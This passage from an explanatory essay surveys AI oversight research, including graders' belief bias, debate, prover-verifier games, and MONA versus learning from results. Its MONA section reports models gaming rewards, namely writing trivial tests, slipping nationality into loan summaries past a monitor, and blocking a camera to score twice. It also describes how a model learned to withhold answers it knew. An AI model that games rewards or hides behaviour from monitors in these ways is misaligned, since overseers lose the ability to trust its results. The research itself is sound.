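To check whether those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers.

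| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Former capitals Llama then refused | Former capitals Qwen then refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The trained models exaggerated the judges' biases. One judge rejected 84 percent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day ones. The model it trained refused 89 percent and 5 percent respectively, which is close to a rule of refusing only on former states.

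Errors that followed no pattern didn't spread like this. When a judge wrongly accepted a particular answer, the model memorised it for that question, with almost no effect on its answers to new ones. This fits the distinction between random and systematic errors, and suggests the contractor's rejections would do the most harm if the answers she disbelieves share an obvious feature.

The models could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for about 95 percent of the former capitals it had been refusing. This partly supports the idea that a system can retain a correct answer and withhold it, although a model that says "I don't know" isn't simulating anyone's opinion. More frequent grading errors could do deeper damage. On another set of questions, a crude answer key rejected more than a third of all correct answers, and four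 of six Qwen models trained on it began refusing every question. When forced to answer, those four were right only 4 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent before training.

The usual measurements did not detect the withheld capitals. Models trained by the strict judges withheld about as many known answers overall as models trained with equally strict random rejections (25.5 and 26.6 per 100 questions), but on different questions. Adding judges didn't help either. A majority vote of five AI judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers because the judges shared the same doubt.

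This shows that a grader's doubt about true answers can teach a model to stop giving them. It does not show that a model will replace them with plausible falsehoods. The graders were AI models, and the questions had short, unsurprising answers, such as Rome being the capital of the Roman Empire. The models could also always get half a point safely by declining to answer. The link-road example has no such option, and the plausible wrong answer scores 0.71.

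## Can reasoning be judged without being swayed by its conclusion?

A grader who distrusts surprising answers does much more damage in training than one who makes just as many mistakes at random. So it would help to stop the conclusion from influencing her verdicts, even if they became no more accurate overall. The most direct way is to hide the conclusion from her.

### Hiding the conclusion

The valid cigarette syllogism from the Plymouth experiments can be rewritten in letters. Let A stand for addictive things, B for inexpensive things and C for cigarettes:

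No A are B.

Some C are B.

So some C are not A.

Some C are B, and no A is B, so at least one C is not an A. The argument is valid, and nothing in it sounds false any more. The invalid version has the same premises but concludes that some A are not C. This doesn't follow. In a world with only two things, one that is A and C and another that is B and C, both premises are true but the only A is a C.

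Replacing an argument's content with letters should change how readily people accept it, but not how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. In the 22 studies that Trippas and colleagues reanalysed, this ability, called discrimination, was about 0.65 whether or not people believed the conclusion. If discrimination stayed the same with letters and the threshold for accepting an argument moved to zero, which favours neither answer, people would still reject 37 percent of valid arguments and accept 37 percent of invalid ones. But these errors would no longer depend on how plausible the conclusion was, so training would still reward correct answers more often than wrong ones.

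Unfamiliar technical terms can have the same effect as letters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give an example from mathematics. The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that this follows, and she has no opinion about them that could bias her judgment. Irving and colleagues leave open whether people can reliably check logic in words they don't understand.

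Hiding an argument's subject does harm when a premise is false. If a letter replaced the name of the condition, the argument from the pneumonia records would be that patients with condition H died less often than others, that future patients will face the same risks, and that patients with H can therefore go home. Nobody would object to that version. In the real case, the researchers found the fault because they knew the condition was asthma and that sending asthmatic patients home was absurd.

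A developer could divide the work, so that one overseer checks the steps with letters in place of the terms, and another checks the premises in plain words without learning where they lead. For the link road, a surveyor could confirm how long the bridges take to cross. Dividing the work would not have helped with the pneumonia records, because "future patients will face the same risks" sounds harmless until you know what the hospital plans to do. Plain words can also reveal the conclusion, since anyone asked how drivers would behave without the link road can guess that someone wants to close it.

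### Checking one step at a time

Overseers can also judge an argument one step at a time. The link-road argument divides into small calculations, such as how long 2,000 cars take to cross a bridge. Only the last step, that closing the link saves time, sounds absurd, and overseers can check it just by comparing a 65-minute trip with an 80-minute one.

The contractor checked all of these steps, found no mistake, and rejected the answer anyway. So checking step by step helps only if the developer combines her verdicts on the steps and never asks her to judge the whole argument. Even then, a single step can have a surprising conclusion. A longer version of the argument might first prove that drivers who each choose their fastest route can all end up slower, which many people would find as hard to believe as the final answer.

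Small errors also add up. If an overseer passes each sound step 99 percent of the time, an argument with 100 sound steps passes only 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37 percent. She would reject most correct arguments of that length without any bias at all. The developer could have three people check each step and go by the majority. Suppose that each of them also misses a bad step 20 percent of the time:

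| Chance that the whole argument passes | One checker per step | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sound steps | 37% | 97% |
| 99 sound steps and one bad one | 7% | 10% |

The likelihood ratio, which measures how much evidence a pass provides, rises from 5 to nearly 10. This assumes that the checkers make mistakes independently. If all three reject the same step because it is surprising, the majority vote rejects it too. Zhang and colleagues base the guarantees of their framework for questioning a language model on the same two rates: how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Users of the framework have to supply both rates.

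It matters a great deal whether the overseer must judge that a claim follows from the claims directly beneath it or that it is true, which depends on everything beneath it. Suppose a claim rests on ten others, each of which rests on ten more, each of which rests on ten facts. Judging whether the top claim is true then means checking 111 inferences and 1,000 facts. If each sound inference or true fact has a 99 percent chance of passing its check, the chance that all of them pass is about one in 70,000. A single path from the top claim down to one fact has only three inferences and one fact to check, so a sound path passes 96 percent of the time, but it is difficult to know which path to check.

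### How debate picks the step

In debate, the opponent chooses which part of an argument to examine. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them herself, but she can ask for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to 78,499, at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to a wrong one. They halve that range again, and after about 20 rounds the dishonest debater is left claiming that a particular number is prime when it isn't. The judge only has to add small sums and check whether that one number is prime.

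An honest debater could defend closing the link road in the same way. If the opponent says that removing a road can't speed up traffic, the honest debater asks which step is wrong. The opponent might dispute that a bridge with 2,000 cars takes 20 minutes to cross, and the judge can check this by dividing by 100. She doesn't have to find the conclusion plausible, but she must be willing to let this small point decide the debate.

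Debate rules have to stop a losing debater from switching objections whenever one fails. Irving and colleagues tested such a rule with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, and it was right 59 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 89 percent of the time if the dishonest one had to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance, and 74 percent if not. The program had no built-in view of which digit was plausible, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge already finds one answer more plausible than another.

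Irving and colleagues say belief bias might make the method fail. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the honest reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. In the link road example, the debaters might not defend the assumption that drivers switch to the faster route, and a judge who doubts it might reject the answer. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, changing the instructions, training judges, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. A vote helps only if judges tend to be right more than half the time. With five independent judges, the majority is right 68 percent of the time if each judge is right 60 percent of the time, but only 32 percent of the time if each is right 40 percent of the time.

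Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. If the judge is biased but willing to adjust when someone points out the bias, debate could produce unbiased answers. If she won't accept arguments against her beliefs, the winning strategy is to tell her what she wants to hear, and debate makes the bias worse. They suspect that debate works above some threshold of ability, but they call this only an intuition and don't know which side of the threshold people are on.

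They also ran a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. In one, even the layperson who was present for the debate picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected it but didn't know about it. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

### Debate with judges who start out wrong

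In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on human judges. About half the judges started with a correct general belief about an obscure scientific or technological development, and half with a mistaken one. Some, for example, thought that supersonic airliners had never existed. They had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for such aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

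Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while consultancy left it at about 50 percent. When several judges combined their verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. Judges who were less confident at the start gained more from debate. Similarly, the confidently wrong judges in the COVID-19 experiment were the hardest to correct.

These results are encouraging, but 58 percent is not far above a coin toss. Most people know little about the topics debated, so many judges probably had no firm belief to give up. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 51 to 58 percent, which could easily be chance.

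Rhetorical tricks can also turn judges against the side that is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Only 30 percent of participants could tell which side had used a trick. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates. They didn't test the influence of prior beliefs, which they considered hard to manipulate through text alone.

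A 2025 proposal would counter such influences by adding a third AI system to a debate. This system, trained on data from psychology experiments, would estimate how likely each claim is to exploit a human bias, then block the riskiest claims or warn the judge about them. Judges would also rate the truth of each claim and their confidence in it, so researchers could measure how well they tell true claims from false ones. Nobody has shown that an AI system can reliably spot claims that exploit bias. The filter is also aimed at manipulation, but people can reject a surprising truth when nobody is manipulating them. To correct for that, a developer would need to know how much more strictly each judge assesses an argument when she disbelieves its conclusion.

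### When neither debater can find the flaw

An opponent in a debate may know that an argument has a flaw and still be unable to find it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem, and it appeared in early debate experiments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the example of a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, so at least one of the claims about the ranges must be false. But identifying a false claim requires finding a factor, which neither can do in a reasonable time, so the honest debater has to guess and will almost certainly lose.

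When an overseer finds a conclusion absurd, an opponent's failure to find a flaw in the argument is weaker evidence for the conclusion than it seems. The argument may be correct, or someone may have built it so that nobody can find the mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules. One system, the *prover*, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives probabilities for those claims instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then has to pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The estimator wins if neither side can locate the flaw. For example, if one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and so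 gain very little.

Some correct arguments also lose, because the prover's argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts must not add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ (rho) is a fixed number. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 steps and depends on all of them, ρ is 100, and a 1 percent doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

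The protocol rejects a correct argument when every available way of splitting it up is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one of the same kind. The rules therefore produce false rejections even when nobody disbelieves the conclusion. Surprising results often depend on long chains of exact steps, so the protocol could exclude many of the answers that overseers are already inclined to reject.

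The work is purely theoretical. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an early version. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems and notes that the earlier protocol guarantees good results only on average.

### Training systems to give arguments that people can check

The methods so far take the system's argument as given. A developer can also train the system to write arguments that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and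 wrong ones in its sneaky role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions, and repeated the process for several rounds.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer and stranger until they were largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models. Training with the prover-verifier game kept the helpful solutions as easy to check as at the start, but the model gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss a *legibility tax*.

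Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60 percent with the original prover-verifier game and 80 percent without it. They avoided the loss by using two models, a solver trained only to be right and a translator that rewrites its solutions to be easy to check. The solver's accuracy was 57.0 percent before translation and 56.9 percent after. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3 percent, though they say this may be partly because the model had no room to work out the answer before writing its proof. They used small, older models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

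This kind of training could make it more likely that a system learns to argue for surprising truths more clearly, the hopeful outcome described in the previous section. It rewards clear arguments for right answers and trains the verifier to resist convincing arguments for wrong ones. But it requires problems with known answers, and it has been tried only where nobody has a reason to disbelieve the result. One problem, for example, asks for the age of a girl's father, which is 45. An overseer who rejects such a solution has probably lost track of the steps. The contractor, however, had followed every step of the traffic argument, so a clearer version might not have changed her mind.

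### Measuring the overseer

Whichever method a developer uses, it would help to know how often overseers reject correct answers for being surprising. The developer can measure this by mixing answers already known to be right or wrong into the ones overseers grade. The planted answers should include all four types from the traffic example, because if all the surprising ones were correct, overseers might notice and start accepting anything that sounded odd.

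Researchers already test AI models this way. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition with 960 syllogisms, divided evenly among the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. Entrants lost points if believability influenced their answers. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures belief bias as the difference in accuracy between problems where logic and belief agree and problems where they conflict. For the Plymouth students, that difference is 47 percentage points. This figure averages their extra false rejections of unbelievable conclusions (33 points) and their extra false acceptances of believable ones (61 points), so a developer who wants to know about false rejections needs the separate rates.

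An audit also needs many planted answers. If an overseer rejects 22 of 50 surprising correct answers, her true rejection rate could plausibly be from 30 to 58 percent. With 400 such answers, the margin of error would be about five points either way.

The developer can then use the overseers' confidence ratings to move their threshold for surprising answers. Whether this reduces errors depends on how many of the system's surprising answers are correct. Take an overseer who judges surprising answers as the Plymouth students judged unbelievable conclusions, and move her threshold to zero, so that she makes each kind of error 24 percent of the time:

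| Surprising answers that are correct | Errors per 100 with her own threshold | Errors per 100 with the threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 13 | 24 |
| 50 in 100 | 27 | 24 |
| 90 in 100 | 41 | 24 |

If the system is weak, most of its surprising answers are wrong, so the overseer's strictness is useful and the correction nearly doubles her errors. If the system is strong, the correction removes about four in ten of her errors. The planted answers don't show which case applies, because the developer chose how many of them would be correct. To find out, someone has to investigate a random sample of the system's own surprising answers thoroughly enough to learn which are right.

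### Isolating disbelief

Even a good audit leaves doubt about why people reject surprising answers. Those answers may come with harder arguments, and people may reject them because of the difficulty rather than the surprise. An experiment could rule this out by changing how plausible a conclusion seems while keeping the argument the same.

Suppose researchers recruit people who think that closing a road can't speed up traffic. They tell a random half, truthfully, that cities have sometimes closed a road and seen traffic improve, but they don't explain why. Everyone then reads the same argument for closing the link road and answers two questions: whether the steps follow, and whether the conclusion is true. The informed group has good reason to be more confident in the conclusion, but no extra reason to think that the steps follow. If it accepts the steps more often, the difference is due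 to its belief in the conclusion. Some participants would get a version with a bad step, to show whether the informed group had stopped checking. Others would get a version with letters in place of the roads and traffic, to show whether hiding the subject removes the difference.

The main difficulty is finding enough surprising truths that the participants don't already know. Irving and Askell require that the experimenters know the right answer, that the judge doesn't, and that the wrong answer is plausible. For this test, the judge must also think the right answer is unlikely. The conclusion must therefore be obscure enough that she hasn't heard it, but about something familiar enough that she has an opinion. Machine-checked proofs establish any number of conclusions with certainty, but most people have no opinion about those conclusions. Famous surprises such as Braess's paradox are in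 textbooks, and new ones, like the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, don't stay unknown for long.

Researchers could invent a field, as Koehler did with his research questions, and give people background material that makes the true answer seem unlikely. This would produce as many counterintuitive answers as they wanted, but people give up a belief they acquired ten minutes ago more easily than one they have held for years. Researchers could also use mistakes that experts have since corrected, such as those found when GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the answer keys in TheoPhysEval. Other specialists could judge Astra's answers to those problems without knowing the outcome. However, there are only a few such problems, and people have been able to verify the answers to all of them. Overseers would probably reject correct answers more often when the answers are further beyond what people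 can verify, and no audit can plant such answers.

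## Should AI systems be limited to strategies their overseers can follow?

A system much more capable than its overseers may find strategies whose value none of them can see. Its developer can reward any strategy that works, or only strategies an overseer expects to work. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued for each approach.

### The case for learning from results

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from what happens when they act. David Silver worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They object to rewarding systems for human approval, which they describe as prejudgment, because a system trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters underappreciate. Its performance therefore hits "an impenetrable ceiling". The contractor who rejected the road closure limited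 the traffic system in this way.

Silver and Sutton also point out that expert opinion changes. A system trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of gods, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will have to do the same.

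Silver and Sutton propose *grounded rewards*, which are based on outcomes in the system's environment. An AI language tutor might be rewarded for its student's exam results, and a system looking for stronger materials might be rewarded for measured tensile strength. People's reports also count if they describe a result. Silver and Sutton consider the opinion of someone who has eaten a cake, for example, a better guide than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

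No single measurement captures everything a user wants, so they leave the choice of target partly to human feedback. In their sketch, a neural network turns measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network is then adjusted according to how satisfied the user says she is. Once a little human feedback has set the target, the system learns how to reach it from a lot of experience. If people became worried about a system rewarded for making paperclips, their concern could be used to change the reward before the system did serious damage.

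Silver and Sutton admit that this guarantees nothing, that people would have fewer chances to intervene, and that the systems might be harder to interpret. But they can point to successes such as AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver has since left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) quotes his aim to "go beyond what humans know".

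### The case for rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Farquhar and colleagues worry about *reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its developer would not want*. They worry most about hacks that take several steps, because an early step can corrupt the evaluation of a later one, and people may never notice. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), removes the incentive for such hacks without requiring anyone to detect them.

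Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA replaces the second part with an opinion:

reward now + overseer's approval

Approval is the overseer's forecast of how much an action will help later, made without seeing its results. A system that sets up a trick for later gets no reward when the trick works, so training doesn't reinforce the set-up unless the overseer likes it for some other reason.

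The experiments covered three environments and, in the main comparisons, gave both methods the same rewards. Only ordinary training credited earlier steps for later rewards.

In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward counted whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough, and gave ten times as much weight to the code. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on thorough tests the researchers had held back.

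The second environment involved loan applications. The researchers invented data in which Welsh applicants should always get the loan and English applicants never should, while an applicant's cash flow gave the right answer 70 percent of the time. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. With ordinary training, the model scored nearly perfectly, which was impossible without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants, and the monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The model trained with MONA scored about 70 percent, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

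The third was a game on a four-by-four grid. The system was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, where a camera would see it and end the game. If the system blocked the camera with one box, it could score with both. Using data the original team released, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the ordinary system used this trick 91.5 percent of the time and played as intended 7.7 percent of the time. The MONA system never used the trick and played as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

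These results show MONA's benefit, but not how much performance is lost by excluding good strategies that overseers can't follow. In every environment, the behaviour the researchers wanted was easy to understand, so there was no such strategy to exclude. The researchers had also chosen environments that rewarded cheating.

### What the limit costs

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA, which prevents systems from learning harmful strategies that nobody understands, also prevents them from learning "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". They write that AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. They think ordinary training could safely reward that move because the goal of Go is perfectly specified, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward might be wrong, a strange strategy that scores well could be a discovery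 or an exploitation of the error, and people may not be able to tell which.

Under MONA, a system can use plans its overseer couldn't have thought of, because she may still recognise them as good, and the system can explain a plan before she rates it. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can do at least as well as an expert. If the approval for each Go move equals the expert's true chance of winning from the resulting position, a system that always picks the move with the highest approval wins at least as often as the expert would. But the proof assumes that approval is accurate, so the guarantee no longer holds if the overseer underrates surprising moves.

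Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid game with approval learned from examples. The best such system never used the camera trick, but it played as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. This doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because a system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. It also doesn't show that learned approval must perform this badly, because Heath trained the system for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once.

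Some people would accept even more false rejections. One commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post about MONA suggests telling raters to score a leap they can't follow, even a correct one, lower than several smaller steps to the same conclusion. That would teach a system to spell out its reasoning whenever the reasoning can be broken into steps the rater understands, but it would also rule out conclusions that can't be reached that way.

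MONA also does nothing about errors within a single step. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post by the researchers, notes that the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate one response at a time, is already much like MONA. The contractor's verdict on the road closure was such a rating, so under MONA she would still have rewarded the plausible wrong answer. A developer who used MONA could therefore miss discoveries and still end up with a system that tells people what they expect to hear.

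Farquhar and colleagues recommended that developers of 2025 systems improve monitoring instead of using MONA, because they could probably still detect reward hacking and correct it before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. In those cases, they warned, training a system against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because it favours whatever misbehaviour the monitor misses.

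### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is partly about how often an incomprehensible strategy that scores well is good. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 incomprehensible strategies work. In Go, a losing strategy can't score as a win, so every high scorer is good. But if, with a flawed reward, one in a thousand of the other strategies also scores well, then about ten bad strategies score well, and a high scorer is as likely to be bad as good.

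Training makes this worse because it favours whichever strategy scores highest. In the grid game, honest play earned one point and cheating earned two. In the loan task, honest decisions scored 70 percent and cheating scored nearly 100. If the best way to cheat scores higher than the best honest strategy, a thorough enough search will tend to find it, however rare such tricks are.

Neither side has measured how often strategies that overseers can't follow succeed or fail outside examples that suit its case. The successes Silver and Sutton cite come from games and formal proofs, where the reward is almost impossible to game. They acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind didn't progress from these closed problems to open-ended ones. The failures Farquhar and colleagues describe come from rewards with a known flaw.

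The two sides also disagree about whether people can fix a bad reward in time. Silver and Sutton expect to correct it by trial and error. Farquhar and colleagues expect that, as systems improve, people will miss some failures and be unable to fix others. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts Silver and Sutton's forecast of powerful systems that learn from experience, but strongly disagrees that the pair know how to make such systems care about people. In the comments, he expects ordinary trial and error to keep fixing problems such as flagrant lying, though he calls irreversible actions a special case. Another commenter expects developers to fix every failure they test for, and those fixes to work until a more extreme situation arises.

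As an AI system gets further ahead of its overseer, using MONA to limit it to what she understands should prevent more harm but also give up more discoveries. She can follow most of the good ideas and catch most of the tricks of a system that is only slightly ahead of her, but not of one that is far ahead.

### A game, a drug and a climate policy

Results are clearly the better reward for Go, and Farquhar and colleagues don't dispute this. That is because of how Go is scored, not because it is a game. The grid game was just as harmless and quick to play, but its score rewarded the wrong thing.

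If a system proposed a heart drug and no pharmacologist could follow its reasoning, an overseer who had to forecast the drug's benefits would probably reject it. But trials can establish that a treatment works before anyone can explain why. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because patients do better on it, although nobody fully understands how it works. Trials also take time, which Silver and Sutton suggest may naturally slow AI progress.

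But it matters which result is measured. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. An overseer's forecast and a reward based on heartbeat measurements would both have favoured the drugs, and only counting deaths exposed the mistake.

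An overseer using MONA could still approve a trial of the strange drug without believing that it works, as long as she thinks the chance that it does is worth the cost and risk of the trial. She can then use the results to judge the next step. The system would get the same approval for proposing the trial whether the drug succeeded or failed, so it would have no incentive to rig the trial. However, it would learn to propose drugs that look worth testing, which may not be the ones that work.

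Both approaches work poorly for long-term climate policy. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system working on global warming might earn reward from measured carbon dioxide levels. If each policy took 20 years to show its effect, the system would get five results a century, while AlphaProof learned from 100 million proofs. It would have to learn from simulations or early indicators instead, and people would have to judge beforehand whether these predicted the long-term result, so the system would again depend on human prejudgment. A policy could also reduce emissions by wrecking the economy, and user feedback would help only if people noticed the damage while they could still reverse it.

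Forecasts of how a policy will play out over a century are also unreliable, so an overseer would wrongly reject some good policies. The case for requiring her to understand the policy is still strongest here, because nobody can go back and choose differently after a mistake.

### Between acceptance and rejection

Developers can combine approaches. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts actual rewards for the next M steps and relies on approval after that. A larger M usually improves performance but also lets the system learn tricks that take more steps. In a version of the grid game where blocking the camera took more boxes, the system could safely look further ahead. But developers seldom know how many steps the shortest trick takes.

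In the comments on the MONA post, one of the researchers suggests also letting the overseer of a computer-using system see the immediate result of each action before rating it. Another commenter would let her undo the action if the result looks bad. Showing her the whole outcome would defeat the purpose. In the loan task, the hidden references to nationality came back when the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary.

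An overseer can also refuse to act on a claim without marking it wrong. She can record it for later testing, and the developer can leave it out of the training data. In the earlier example of a biased grader, training reduced the share of correct answers from 60 to 25 percent. If the grader had set those answers aside, the share would have stayed near 60 percent, unless the reward model learned the same bias from other answers.

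Someone then has to test a random sample of the recorded claims. Suppose the overseer has set aside 400 claims, and 2 out of 20 chosen at random prove correct. That suggests about 40 of the 400 are correct, though the true number could plausibly be from 5 to 127. She would at least learn whether she was right to dismiss nearly all of them.

Rewarding the system for each claim that passes would bring back its incentive to influence the test. The developer can instead use the results to teach the overseers. If a road closure works and an engineer explains why, the overseers will be more willing to approve the next one. If nobody can explain why it worked, they have learned something about the system's record but still can't judge its next proposal on its merits.

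Small trials have limits as well. If 300 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. A system might also behave well in a trial because it recognises the trial as a test, and some plans work only at full scale.

The road closure is one of them. Suppose the city cautiously bars only a tenth of its 4,000 drivers from the link road. The 400 barred drivers split evenly between the two routes, while the other 3,600 cross both bridges. Each bridge carries 3,800 cars and takes 38 minutes to cross. The barred drivers need 83 minutes, three more than before the trial, and everyone else needs 76. A planner comparing the two groups would conclude that closing the link makes the drive seven minutes longer, but closing it to everyone would cut the trip to 65 minutes. To test the idea fairly, the city has to close the link to everyone for a limited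 time.
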